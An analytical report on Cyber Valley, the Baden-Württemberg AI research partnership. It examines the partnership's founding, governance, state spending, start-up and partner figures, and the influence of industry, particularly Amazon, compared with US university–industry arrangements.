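# Cyber Valley as a European model of public–private AI research partnership

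## What Cyber Valley is and its place in German AI policy

Cyber Valley is a partnership for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics in Tübingen and Stuttgart, two cities in the south-western German state of Baden-Württemberg. It was launched on 15 December 2016 by the state government, the universities of both cities, a group of large companies and the Max Planck Society, which runs publicly funded institutes for basic research. Its company partners are mostly carmakers and their suppliers, along with Amazon. Politicians and participants usually call it Europe's largest AI research consortium. It was the first "innovation campus", a funding format that Baden-Württemberg has since used for other fields, including quantum technology and defence.

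### Origins

The idea for Cyber Valley came from the Max Planck Society, which in 2011 had founded the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) as a single institute with sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley Kurzporträts der Partner* (2016) lists machine learning, image recognition, robotics and biological systems as the research areas in Tübingen, and micro- and nanorobotics, self-organisation and "learning" materials as those in Stuttgart. In 2016 the society brought the state, the two universities and industry together around the institute.

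In *Das Cyber Valley*, a background paper for the launch, the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg argued that the path from basic AI research to a product is often very short, that start-ups close to the research drive this process, and that science and business therefore need to work closely together. The planners wanted the Stuttgart–Tübingen region to do for AI what Stanford had done for digital technology.

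The first plan was fairly modest, with five research groups at MPI-IS, four at the universities, and another five at MPI-IS to follow. It also included ten professorships. Each university would set up two jointly with MPI-IS, the state would pay for two more at each, and companies would endow the remaining two. A joint doctoral school, which opened in July 2017, was to train 100 people in six years.

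Under Max Planck rules, the leaders of the new groups would win their posts on scientific merit and bring their own topics, so in December 2016 nobody could yet say what the groups would study. The government added in the same paper that, whatever the topics, the declared goal was to move results quickly into application. Both points matter for any later judgement about industry influence.

### When Amazon joined

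Accounts differ on whether Amazon was a founding member of Cyber Valley. Cyber Valley's anniversary text, *2016* (2026), lists it among the consortium's members "at its founding". But the launch press release, Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley* (2016), and the Max Planck Society's announcement from the time, *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley*, both name the same six companies: Bosch, Daimler, Porsche, BMW, ZF Friedrichshafen and Facebook. Neither list includes Amazon or IAV, a Berlin automotive engineering firm that is also counted as a founder today.

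Ten months later, on 23 October 2017, Amazon and the Max Planck Society announced that Amazon planned a research centre next to MPI-IS and would put €1.25 million into Cyber Valley research groups, the same sum as the other company partners (Amazon, 2017). The society titled its own report *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*. By then, Facebook was no longer on the lists of partners and IAV had been added.

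A third date comes from the state's science ministry, which in May 2025 answered questions from a member of the state parliament. Its reply, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025), includes a table of company partners and the day each partnership began.

| Company | Named at the launch in December 2016 | Partner since, according to the ministry |
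|---|---|---|
| Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz) | yes | 5 July 2018 |
| Porsche | yes | 26 July 2018 |
| BMW | yes | 16 August 2018 |
| IAV | no | 13 November 2018 |
| Amazon | no | 1 December 2018 |
| Bosch | yes | 6 December 2018 |
| ZF Friedrichshafen | yes | 14 December 2018 |
| Facebook | yes | not in the table |

Amazon was not a founder of Cyber Valley in December 2016. It declared its intention to join in October 2017 and became a formal partner on 1 December 2018, in the same round of agreements as the original companies. All seven "founding partners" have a date in the second half of 2018, which probably marks a signed agreement. Bosch and ZF have later dates than Amazon, although they belonged to the project from its first day. The title "founding partner" therefore does not show whether a company was involved from the start. An official text for the fifth anniversary, carried by the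 portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW, already described Amazon as starting the project in 2016.

### Who belongs to it

Cyber Valley has no membership list for its scientists. When a member of parliament asked how many professors belonged to it, the ministry replied that it did not count them. In its view, researchers at the participating institutions belong if their work deals with AI, machine learning or robotics, even if only for the length of a project. A computer science professor in Stuttgart can therefore belong to Cyber Valley without having joined it, which makes claims about the network's size hard to check. The state had paid for four additional professorships under the scheme, and the universities generally fund the rest from their ordinary budgets.

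The scientific core of Cyber Valley, which the state calls the Cyber Valley Innovation Campus, has included MPI-IS and the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart from the beginning. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research, joined with two institutes in 2019. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen followed in 2024. It is the first institute of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had shown interest in 2016. Cyber Valley gives 2024 as the year KIT joined, while the ministry describes Karlsruhe as a site that the campus is adding step by step "from 2025". Both dates fit if KIT agreed to join in 2024 and began to take part in 2025.

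The innovation campus signs no contracts with companies, but individual institutes and professors may sign their own. The ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that it does not know of these contracts because it receives no systematic reports of them. This is a considerable gap in its knowledge, given that the state presents the network as a model of cooperation with industry.

Cyber Valley signs contracts in its own name through Cyber Valley GmbH, a limited company that took over from the earlier project office in December 2021. The state finances the company and owns 51% of it, and the Max Planck Society owns the other 49%. The company provides services and does no research. According to Cyber Valley, it had 15 permanent employees in October 2025, in departments for science, for communication and society, and for business.

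The partners debated which legal form to choose. Florian Mayer, the company's managing director, recalls in Cyber Valley's *2021* (2026) that they also considered a non-profit company and an association. The GmbH structure gave formal control to two shareholders, who appoint and dismiss all six members of the Cyber Valley supervisory board. Petra Olschowski chaired the board as science minister. Neither the founding companies nor the universities own shares in the GmbH, so any influence Amazon or Bosch may have on the research does not come from shareholder votes.

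The GmbH has expanded the partnership. In April 2025 it had 94 start-ups in its network and 32 other partners, including the Stuttgart region's chamber of commerce and a federal innovation agency. Apart from the seven founding companies, none of the 32 had a starting date before July 2023.

### From dialogue to acceptance

At the launch, the partners set out to create a centre for basic research with an international reputation and a platform for founding companies. They have not always given the two aims equal weight. Michael Black, a director at the basic research institute MPI-IS, says in the Cyber Valley anniversary text that start-ups "were always the goal".

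In 2016 Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, also promised to create room for dialogue with the public, because the digital future concerns everyone. According to the anniversary text, however, the consortium's mission from 2016 on was to advocate for the research, development, application "and acceptance" of AI and modern robotics. The word "acceptance" does not appear in the launch press release or the background paper. Mayer calls promoting societal acceptance a core part of the GmbH's mission, arguing that those who neglect the ethical and social consequences of AI risk losing public trust. In 2025 the ministry listed a positive effect on the acceptance of AI among Cyber Valley's achievements.

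Promoting acceptance differs from holding a dialogue, which can end with people rejecting a technology or wanting it changed. An organisation that promotes acceptance has already chosen the outcome it wants. Mayer narrows this difference somewhat by treating critical questions as something the network should take up. Still, the aim of acceptance is hard to reconcile with hosting an open discussion, and the local protests of 2018 centred on these questions of consent.

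### State and federal strategy

Cyber Valley is older than the AI strategies that the federal government and Baden-Württemberg adopted in November 2018. The federal government wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI and to get research results into companies faster. To do this, it promised about €3 billion up to 2025, at least 100 new professorships and a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs. Cyber Valley was the research flagship of Baden-Württemberg's strategy.

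From 2019 the state's economics ministry funded a centre inside Cyber Valley where the two Fraunhofer institutes help small and medium-sized firms use new AI research. The institutes have since carried out more than 180 feasibility studies for companies and start-ups with a concrete idea. The national engineering academy acatech counts Cyber Valley among the state's main AI initiatives and calls it an international lighthouse project.

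Cyber Valley receives federal money through the Tübingen AI Center, which the University of Tübingen and MPI-IS run together. It is one of the AI competence centres that the federal strategy set out to expand, and since 2022 the federal government and the state have funded it jointly on a permanent basis. Much of what outsiders know as Cyber Valley research therefore depends on a national programme as well as on the state government.

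### The innovation campus as a format

Cyber Valley is one of five innovation campuses that Baden-Württemberg had by 2025. The other four cover mobility, health and life sciences, quantum technology and sustainability. The economics ministry explained the reasoning behind them in *Förderinnovationen und Sprunginnovationen in und für Baden-Württemberg* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The state's 2020 innovation strategy had taken up the diagnosis that companies and researchers in Baden-Württemberg tend to improve existing products and seldom develop radically new ones, and the campuses are one response. The state pays universities and research institutes to work together on application-oriented basic research in one field, and lets them choose their priorities. In its most recent budget it moved all five campuses from temporary to structural funding, though in very different amounts.

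Cyber Valley came first, and the state reused its funding format for later innovation campuses, but it is much less clear that the state copied the whole arrangement. The ministry's description of the format includes neither a fixed circle of founding companies nor a state-owned service company, the features that make Cyber Valley unusual as a partnership with industry. Matthias Tröndle, who heads scientific coordination at MPI-IS, calls Cyber Valley a "blueprint" for the later campuses. Susanne Aschhoff, a member of parliament for the governing Greens, gave an anniversary speech in December 2021 under a heading that described the innovation campus as a "success model" (Aschhoff (2021), in *Fünf Jahre Cyber Valley*), but both had reason to be generous.

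### Cyber Valley and the AI park in Heilbronn

In the summer of 2021 the state decided to fund a second large AI site, the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) in Heilbronn, north of Stuttgart. Its other initiators are the city, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation and the companies of the Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl. According to *IPAI expands partner network for AI transformation in Europe*, in the trade magazine Euro Security, IPAI has more than 80 members and partners and plans a 30-hectare campus for about 5,000 specialists, with the first buildings due at the end of 2027.

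On paper, IPAI and Cyber Valley have separate roles. In Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand, Entwicklung und Zukunft der KI-Allianz Baden-Württemberg* (2025), the economics ministry assigned IPAI to work with larger companies that already use AI or are far along in digitalisation, and Cyber Valley to turn top research into applications. Under this division, a car supplier with a working data department would go to IPAI in Heilbronn to develop its use of AI, while a doctoral student in Tübingen who wants to turn a thesis into a company would go to Cyber Valley.

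The division between the two sites is becoming less clear because research is moving to Heilbronn as well. KIT plans to run a graduate centre there jointly with the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, and all three are members of the Cyber Valley campus. KIT's *connAIx* is to have ten professors and more than 60 doctoral students, in a building due for completion in 2029. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Top-Job in Heilbronn* (2026) reported that the state is also spending heavily on a centre for AI applications in the city. IPAI has been a partner of Cyber Valley GmbH since July 2023, so the two sites are not simply rivals, but they will recruit from the same pool of scientists.

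### The government of 2026

Winfried Kretschmann, the Green Minister-President who launched Cyber Valley, governed until 2026. After the state election that year, the Greens and the Christian Democrats (CDU) agreed on a new coalition under Cem Özdemir, also a Green. The preamble to Grüne und CDU Baden-Württemberg's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2026) promises a new beginning rather than a mere continuation. On research, though, it makes much the same argument as the 2016 launch, that the state has good ideas but far more of them must become successful companies.

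The government's first steps suggest continuity. Özdemir visited Cyber Valley in September, its tenth year (Südwest Presse, *Zehn Jahre Cyber Valley in Tübingen*, 2026). A sixth innovation campus, for security and defence, started in October (KIT, *Innovation Campus for Security and Defense Launched*, 2026). The new coalition inherited that project from Kretschmann, who had announced it in July 2025, as a Social Democratic member of parliament noted in *Geplanter Innovationscampus Sicherheit und Verteidigung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The coalition has kept the format that began with Cyber Valley and extended it to a field far more contentious than mobility or sustainability.

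The state government was slower to set out its own technology priorities. In a motion to the state parliament on 22 June 2026, Social Democrats asked when the government would present the high-tech strategy announced in the coalition agreement and which new measures it was planning for the next two-year budget (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026).

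## Official figures on size, spending and results

### The claim to be Europe's largest

The best-known claim about Cyber Valley is that it is the largest of its kind in Europe, but descriptions of that kind vary. In its fifth-anniversary press release, Cyber Valley (2021) called itself Europe's largest research consortium in AI "with partners from science and industry". In the press release *Bald 70 KI-Ausgründungen*, the state science ministry (Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg, 2024) wrote that Cyber Valley is now regarded as Europe's largest centre for AI and modern robotics, without saying by whom. In June 2026, Cyber Valley's English home page was titled *Europe’s largest and leading center for excellence in AI and modern robotics*, which added a claim about quality.

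Elsewhere on the same website, Cyber Valley describes itself more modestly as "one of Europe's largest and leading centers for excellence". The state's image campaign is the least careful, because in it the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg calls Cyber Valley GmbH the largest research consortium, although the GmbH does no research.

These versions of the claim need different evidence. To show that a consortium is the largest, one could count its member institutions or add up their spending on it. A centre is large if many scientists work there. Citations or prizes would be better evidence of excellence than headcount. "One of the largest" only requires a place near the top, but someone still has to define how many organisations that includes. None of these texts includes a measure, so the claim can only be judged by comparison with similar organisations.

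Sweden's Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is Cyber Valley's obvious rival in funding. WASP started in 2015, will run until at least 2034 and has 7.2 billion kronor in total, or about €650 million at eleven kronor to the euro. Baden-Württemberg had committed about €433 million to Cyber Valley by the end of 2024, some of it running to 2033. The Hector Foundations have pledged another €100 million for the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen over at least ten years. The two sums total about €533 million, so WASP is larger on these figures.

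The comparison is rough. WASP's budget also covers software research and includes contributions from Swedish universities and companies. The German figure leaves out the ordinary budgets of the universities and institutes and the federal share of the Tübingen AI Center. A complete budget for Cyber Valley might approach or exceed the Swedish one, but the ministry has not provided one.

Although WASP is a national programme, it fits the phrase "research consortium with partners from science and industry" at least as well as Cyber Valley does. It has six partner universities, according to Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP*, and another 80 companies and organisations take part. One of the six, Uppsala, previously had only associated groups and became a full partner in February (Uppsala University, 2026).

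The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) is a nearer comparison for staff numbers. The city's two large universities run it together, with permanent federal and Bavarian funding. MCML reports more than 70 principal investigators (scientists who lead their own research) and associates, plus over 350 junior members. A job advertisement from the Technical University of Munich (2025) put the number of principal investigators at 80.

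Cyber Valley has no headcount to compare with these figures. If, as the ministry holds, everyone who works on AI at its institutions belongs to Cyber Valley, it may well be bigger than the Munich centre (MCML). But the same rule applied in Munich would count every AI researcher at both universities, whether or not they belong to MCML. Under this rule, Cyber Valley also grows whenever an institution joins. When KIT joined, all of its AI researchers were added without any new appointments.

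The number of partners is also of little use for comparing Cyber Valley with WASP. Cyber Valley has seven founding companies, 32 partners including those that joined later, or 126 including the start-ups in its network. It is ahead of WASP only if a start-up with a few employees is counted the same as a large company such as Bosch.

Other regions make similar claims. In 2026 ELLIS presented its new unit in North Rhine-Westphalia, with more than 40 principal investigators and over 300 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, as part of "one of Europe's largest regional AI research ecosystems". The figures also support calling Cyber Valley "one of the largest". They do not prove that it is the largest by staff or partners, and the published totals for money suggest that the largest is in Sweden.

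### Where the €433 million goes

The €433 million figure comes from the science ministry's May 2025 reply to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, which lists 20 measures. Their totals by purpose are as follows.

| Purpose | State money (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 300.0 | 69% |
| Tübingen AI Center, ELLIS Institute and ELLIS network | 57.0 | 13% |
| Professorships, research groups and doctoral school | 36.3 | 8% |
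| Fraunhofer centre for small and medium-sized firms | 19.0 | 4% |
| Two programmes listed as AISA and IRIS | 10.7 | 2% |
| Project office and Cyber Valley GmbH | 10.0 | 2% |
| Public Advisory Board | 0.17 | 0.04% |

The total is the amount the state had approved for measures already under way at the end of 2024, not the amount it had spent. It overstates past spending because it includes support for professorships from 2018 to 2033 and for the ELLIS Institute until 2032. It also understates what Cyber Valley will cost, because the ministry counted funding for the Tübingen AI Center and Cyber Valley GmbH only up to 2024, although the state continues to fund both.

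More than two thirds of the money is for construction and property. The largest items are three Cyber Valley buildings in Tübingen, at €77 million, €75 million and €61 million. The state also put €41 million into a building for MPI-IS in Tübingen and €23 million into one in Stuttgart, and bought an existing building for €23 million. At least €254 million of this €300 million went to Tübingen, although Cyber Valley is a partnership of two cities.

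The headline sum is a poor guide to how much research the state has paid for because it includes laboratories and offices. These are a normal cost of building up a research site and will last for decades, but they also explain much of the sum's growth. In December 2021 Cyber Valley put the state's investment at around €180 million. The figure has since risen by about €250 million, of which €136 million is for two of the Tübingen buildings. Funding for these two began only in 2023, so they are unlikely to have contributed much to the results the ministry reported in 2025.

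The €19 million for professorships is small by comparison, at just under €300,000 per chair per year if spread evenly over the four extra chairs and all sixteen years. The additional research groups at MPI-IS received €10.6 million, and those at the two universities received less than €1.4 million combined. By the end of 2021, Cyber Valley had nine new groups, matching the number planned for the first stage of the original scheme.

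The €100 million for the ELLIS Institute from the private Hector Foundations is four times what Baden-Württemberg has committed to the institute, and more than five times what the state is spending on Cyber Valley professorships.

The smallest item is the Public Advisory Board, which comments on the ethical and social aspects of research proposals. It received €170,000 for 2019 to 2024, or about €28,000 a year, which is 0.04% of the total. The low figure proves little by itself, because reviewing proposals doesn't require a building. Still, the ministry cites the board as evidence of an early and active dialogue with society.

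### Start-ups and partners

The ministry lists 94 start-ups among Cyber Valley's achievements since 2016. This figure counts the members of a network that opened in November 2019. The network had 30 members in December 2021 and 36 in October 2022, according to Bionity's *Cyber Valley expands start-up and investor networks*. Growth then picked up, and membership reached 67 in June 2024 and 94 in April 2025.

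The network's growth seems to have slowed since then. After admitting four companies in early 2026, Cyber Valley still gave the total as "more than 90". Perhaps some members had left or nobody had updated the phrase. The ministry uses 94 both for the start-ups that have joined since 2016 and for those in the network now. Both figures can be right only if no start-up has ever left or closed.

In its June 2024 press release, the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg explains that existing young companies may join as well as spin-offs. Applicants need intelligent systems at the core of their business and some connection to Cyber Valley, for which a base in Baden-Württemberg is enough. The release still calls all 67 members at that time "Ausgründungen", or spin-offs, which suggests that they were all founded out of Cyber Valley's research.

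The network also picks companies that already look promising. In July 2021 it admitted Aleph Alpha, a developer of language models from Heidelberg, and four other companies, which it had selected for their innovative strength and growth potential (Cyber Valley, 2021). If such a company later does well, its success may be due to this selection rather than to the network's help.

The same problem affects the funding figures. In 2024 the ministry gave three examples of successful members: NEURA Robotics had raised €65 million the previous year; MARKT-PILOT, which helps manufacturers price spare parts, €40 million; and the software-testing company Octomind, €4.8 million. In 2026 Cyber Valley reported that another member, Computomics, had raised €6.3 million. These sums are substantial for young German companies, but the examples are hand-picked, and NEURA alone accounts for almost 60% of the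 total for the ministry's three. A total for all members, with the date each joined, would be much more informative because it would show how much of the money came after a company had access to the network's researchers and investors.

The count of other partners has similar weaknesses. The ministry gives it as "over 32", but its table has exactly 32 entries. It later describes these partners as small and medium-sized companies and industry, but they include the chamber of commerce, the federal innovation agency, the German AI association and a centre for company founders. Two others are AI start-ups, which may also be among the 94.

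According to the table, 23 of the 32 partners joined between April 2024 and February 2025. Cyber Valley GmbH evidently recruited hard in those months and reached beyond the car industry. Eight of the 32 partners work in life sciences or medical technology, compared with five in the automotive sector. But partners who joined that late can account for very little of what Cyber Valley achieved in its first eight years. The list also does not show how closely companies work with the scientists, who may sign contracts of their own.

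The more than 180 feasibility studies are firmer evidence. The state is giving the Fraunhofer centre behind them €19 million from 2019 to 2025, so the studies have cost the state at most about €105,000 each on average, and probably less, because the centre also offers other services. The ministry does not report how many of the ideas turned into a product or a new process. The count does not distinguish studies that lead to a machine on the factory floor from those that advise a firm to drop an idea, though such advice can also save the firm a lot of money.

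### Research output

Cyber Valley's reputation rests mostly on its research, but the official texts give fewer figures for research than for any other topic. At the fifth anniversary, Kretschmann said that its publications had taken Cyber Valley "to the top of the relevant rankings", without naming the rankings. In 2025 the ministry pointed to a high citation rate and to the researchers' presence at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, but gave no figures for either.

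The claim that Cyber Valley's research is strong is plausible, and critics of its commercial record agree with it. A ranking would still be hard to interpret, because it would depend on whose papers were counted. The ministry's broad definition would credit Cyber Valley with the work of professors who were in Stuttgart or Tübingen long before 2016, and MPI-IS had already been publishing for five years when Cyber Valley began.

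WASP's record is easier to check because the programme set targets of producing 600 PhDs and recruiting 80 leading researchers. WASP (2025) reported more than 740 doctoral students admitted, over 180 graduates and 75 recruits by April 2025. The number of recruits had reached 83 by May 2026. The programme has met its recruitment target but is still far from its target for graduates. These figures do not measure the quality of the research.

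### Verdicts after ten years

In its 2025 reply, the state government called the relation between Cyber Valley's costs and benefits wholly positive but did not quantify it. It listed spending and achievements in separate answers and cited no independent evaluation. The government was also judging a project that it had helped found and largely funds, and it controls the project's service company.

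The ministry says the state's investments have had a clear leverage effect, which normally means that public money has attracted money from others. In 2021 Cyber Valley reported €7.5 million from industry for research groups, in addition to the Hector pledge. Together these come to about a quarter of the state's €433 million. The true figure is higher, because this leaves out two chairs endowed by industry, the companies' own laboratories and the capital that start-ups have raised. In Sweden, by contrast, a private foundation provides most of WASP's funding, 6.2 billion of 7.2 billion kronor.

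Stuttgarter Nachrichten called Cyber Valley's record mixed, with first-rate research but few products, in *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum*, published on 9 September 2026 as the network celebrated its tenth year in Tübingen. On the same day, the Südwest Presse reported, Tübingen's mayor Boris Palmer used the occasion to appeal to industry.

The government's figures do not refute the Stuttgart paper's verdict, because they count start-ups in a network, partners and feasibility studies, which are steps towards products rather than products themselves. Defending Cyber Valley in 2021, Michael Black of MPI-IS said that the first phase had been about laying foundations and that the next would be about spinning off companies. On that timetable, 2026 is early, but ten years is a long time if, as the state argued at the launch, the path from basic research to a product in AI is often very short. According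 to Südwest Presse's *Cyber Valley Start-up Campus*, new buildings for companies in Tübingen will have space for over 1,000 jobs instead of the 700 once planned.

Even a long list of products would not show that Cyber Valley had caused them. Before 2016, Tübingen already had a strong Max Planck institute and Stuttgart had its car industry, and AI research and investment grew almost everywhere in the following decade. Evaluators would need to compare the region's record before and after 2016 with that of similar regions, and separate the state's contribution from the federal money in the Tübingen AI Center. For the scientists, they could examine what other offers each had and whether Cyber Valley was the deciding factor.

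The effect of Cyber Valley's start-up support is easier to isolate. Since before 2024 it has run an AI Incubator, an eight-week course for founders funded by the Carl Zeiss Foundation. The course reached its eighth round in 2026. If its organisers have kept their records, researchers could compare teams that narrowly won a place with teams that narrowly missed one, checking which still had a company, customers and investors three years later.

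## Company involvement compared with the United States

### What the companies pay

Companies have contributed only a small part of Cyber Valley's funding. According to Cyber Valley's *Frequently asked questions*, companies gave €7.5 million to research groups at MPI-IS and the two universities between 2018 and 2022. That is less than 5% of the €165 million that the public and private partners together planned to invest as a first step. Bosch also endowed a chair for machine learning in Tübingen, and Daimler endowed one for digital entrepreneurship in Stuttgart.

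The €7.5 million equals six payments of €1.25 million, the sum Amazon promised in 2017. Over five years, each payment comes to €250,000 a year, slightly less than the state pays for one of its additional professorships. But Cyber Valley has seven founding companies, and its own accounts differ on which of them paid into the Research Fund, which received most of the money. Its description of the fund gives the number of corporate contributors as six but lists all seven companies. Its report on a symposium for the funded projects lists six, leaving out Mercedes-Benz (Cyber Valley, 2025). The list of six fits the €7.5 million better. Mercedes-Benz, then called Daimler, may have paid for its chair instead of contributing to the fund, although Bosch did both.

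In its July 2017 reply in *Daheim im Innovationsland* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2017), the state's science ministry put state support for Cyber Valley at about €100 million but gave no figure for the companies' contributions.

### Who chooses the projects

The Research Fund had €5 million and has supported 20 projects, an average of at most €250,000 each. The first began in 2020 and the last end in 2026.

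Junior research groups applied with their own ideas. Companies could suggest topics, but the scientists were free to ignore these suggestions. The Public Advisory Board then reviewed each proposal and could ask questions or raise concerns. The Research Fund Board, where the paying companies sit alongside the academic partners, made the final decision. The companies can vote on projects, but scientists hold the majority, so the companies cannot approve a project that all the scientists oppose. Figures on rejected proposals would show whether the company votes ever changed a decision.

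Few groups competed for Cyber Valley's project funding at first. When Cyber Valley announced the second call for proposals, only its nine research groups could apply, and the board had already approved eight projects in the first round. With so few applicants, choosing the group leaders mattered more than later choosing the projects. Cyber Valley recruited the first leaders in 2017 through an international symposium that involved all the founding partners. It is unclear how much say the companies had in those appointments.

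Five of the six companies on the shorter list work mainly or partly for the car industry, but the funded projects include gliders that find rising air, flying robots that observe wild animals, construction with bamboo, weather forecasting and software for learning a musical instrument. A project on robot navigation is closer to the companies' business. This range of projects is fairly good evidence that the companies did not dictate topics. It is weaker evidence against subtler effects, because an applicant who expects company representatives on the board may never submit a proposal they would dislike.

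### Ownership and publication

Inventions belong to the researchers who made them or to their institutions. Cyber Valley wants them to lead to new companies first. If the inventors don't want to found one, the partner companies can apply to use an invention financed by the fund, but they must pay a customary licence fee. Bosch, for example, would have to pay to use a robot controller even if it had helped fund the research. The published rules do not specify whether outside firms can also apply.

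The rules on publication are less explicit. Cyber Valley points out that the Max Planck Society or the universities employ the scientists, and that the German constitution guarantees their freedom of research. This protects a professor who wants to publish an unwelcome result, but it leaves open what happens if the professor has signed a separate contract letting a company delay a paper, for instance while the company applies for a patent. The state has no overview of these contracts, so it could not check how common such clauses are.

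Cyber Valley also has a strong interest in publication, since it treats the number of papers in renowned journals and at conferences as one of the main signs of successful basic research. On that basis, it claimed a place among the world's top ten in machine learning in 2019. However, its count of NeurIPS and ICML papers includes papers from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, so a company laboratory contributed to the ranking that Cyber Valley uses as evidence of successful independent basic research.

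### Amazon's separate agreement

Amazon's ties to Tübingen go well beyond its payment to Cyber Valley. When the company announced it would join, the Max Planck Society also reported Amazon research awards of €420,000 a year for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers at MPI-IS. Three years of these awards would exceed Amazon's total contribution to Cyber Valley.

In 2022 Amazon and the Max Planck Society set up a Science Hub in Tübingen for an initial term of five years. Amazon contributed nearly €700,000 in the first year, almost three times its average annual contribution to Cyber Valley. A framework agreement covers four Max Planck institutes, two of them in Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate, and others may join. It reduces the paperwork for joint projects and regulates intellectual property, but the partners did not announce the terms. They said their teams could publish together.

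One of the hub's first projects, with Amazon Fashion, aimed to create a digital 3D image of a person that quickly captured their size and body shape, whatever they were wearing. The difficulty was telling the clothes from the body. Amazon could use the method to improve online shopping and avoid returns. Most of the doctoral topics listed in Amazon Science's *Amazon and Max Planck Society launch Science Hub* are more basic ones that any machine learning department might study, such as how to draw causal conclusions from data sets that cover different variables.

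### Professors with posts at Amazon

Leading scientists in Cyber Valley have held company posts alongside their public ones. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at MPI-IS since 2011, was also a part-time distinguished scientist and vice-president at Amazon from 2017 to 2023 (Schölkopf, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). In 2023 he became scientific director of the ELLIS Institute.

His fellow director Michael Black came to Amazon through Body Labs, a New York company he had co-founded that modelled human movement and shape. Amazon bought it in 2017. The Max Planck Society announced at the time that Black and Schölkopf would support Amazon's new research centre as distinguished Amazon scholars. However, Amazon Science lists Black as an Amazon Scholar, the company's title for academics who work for it while keeping their posts, from March 2020 to December 2021, so he may have had a different role before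 then.

Matthias Bethge headed the publicly funded Tübingen AI Center while he was an Amazon Scholar. In an interview with Amazon Science, he said he was building a small Amazon laboratory in Tübingen with Schölkopf and three others, mainly to teach machines a general understanding of objects. He argued that universities largely lack the resources to develop marketable products or bear the risk involved, and that Amazon offered doctoral students exciting jobs outside academia.

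Professors may hold company posts, and some of the most senior have done so. The Science Hub also offered Max Planck scientists part-time work at Amazon. This creates a conflict of interest. Of the hub's first six doctoral fellowships, two were with the department that Schölkopf led while he worked for Amazon. Another three involved the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where one of the directors, Bernt Schiele, was an Amazon Scholar. This doesn't prove favouritism, since Amazon would naturally fund research with people it already knew and rated highly. But someone with no job at Amazon should decide whether such a project is good for the institute.

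It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. Schölkopf was known for work on causality before he joined Amazon. Amazon then built a causality team in Tübingen, so he may have influenced the company's research more than it influenced his.

### Three American arrangements

American universities have several kinds of agreement with AI companies. IBM promised $240 million over ten years to the MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab, founded in 2017, where researchers from the university and the company work together under joint leadership. At the University of California, Berkeley, the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR) runs an Open Research Commons for projects with several companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, launched a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years, but only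 the NSF selected the projects.

| Arrangement | Company money | Who chooses | Who owns results | Publication | Professors with company posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Valley Research Fund | €5 million in total | Board with company members and a scientific majority | Researchers or their institutions; partners can buy licences | No explicit rule; constitutional freedom of research | Allowed; several at Amazon |
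| Amazon–Max Planck Science Hub | Nearly €700,000 in the first of five years | Unknown | Set by contract, terms unknown | Joint papers possible | Part-time Amazon jobs are part of the agreement |
| MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab | $240 million over ten years | IBM and MIT jointly | Unknown | Planned from the start | Unknown |
| BAIR industry programme | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open research is the stated purpose | Allowed; Jitendra Malik at Facebook, for example |
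| NSF fairness programme with Amazon | Up to $10 million | NSF alone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

IBM's promised funding for its MIT laboratory averages $24 million a year, while all the Cyber Valley companies together paid the research groups €1.5 million a year. The MIT laboratory would lose the money it was founded on if IBM left, but Cyber Valley's scientists would hardly notice BMW's departure.

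Cyber Valley's companies have less say in choosing projects than IBM has at MIT, but more than Amazon had in the NSF programme. The NSF programme separated funding from project selection more strictly, even though Amazon's share of the funding was much larger than the companies' share in Cyber Valley. Baden-Württemberg could likewise have let the scientists alone choose projects for its Research Fund. It would have lost no company funding unless the companies had made their seats on the board a condition of paying.

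Amazon's role in Tübingen most closely resembles its own partnerships with American universities. According to the Max Planck Society, the Science Hub was the first of its kind outside the United States, and similar collaborations exist with MIT, the University of Washington, UCLA and Columbia University. In this part of its work, Tübingen has adopted an American form of partnership instead of developing a European alternative.

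### The founders' case for competing with America

Supporters of these ties argue that Europe has to offer researchers what they could get in America. In April 2018 a group of European machine learning researchers made this case in an open letter proposing ELLIS, a government-funded European institute with sites in several countries. They warned that Europe was falling behind North America and China and that many of its best people were leaving, and observed that the line between academic and industrial research was disappearing. The institute would offer good pay, intellectual freedom and room to found companies or work with industry.

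Schölkopf and Bethge helped build ELLIS while they worked for Amazon. Bethge told Amazon Science that ELLIS aimed to attract the best talent to Europe and give scientific teams, start-ups and non-profit enterprises the best possible conditions. On this view, a part-time post at Amazon helps keep a scientist in Tübingen. If the Max Planck Society had forbidden such posts, Schölkopf might have joined a company full-time or moved to an American university that allowed them.

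There is some evidence that Cyber Valley could compete for talent. In 2017 its first advertisement for research group leaders drew ten times as many applicants as there were posts, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. But each post also came with a research group and several years of funding, which would attract young scientists even if no companies were involved.

Keeping researchers is harder than attracting them. Schölkopf counts more than 50 former students and postdocs in tenured or tenure-track positions. Others went to company laboratories, including a former student who led OpenAI's reasoning team by October 2025.

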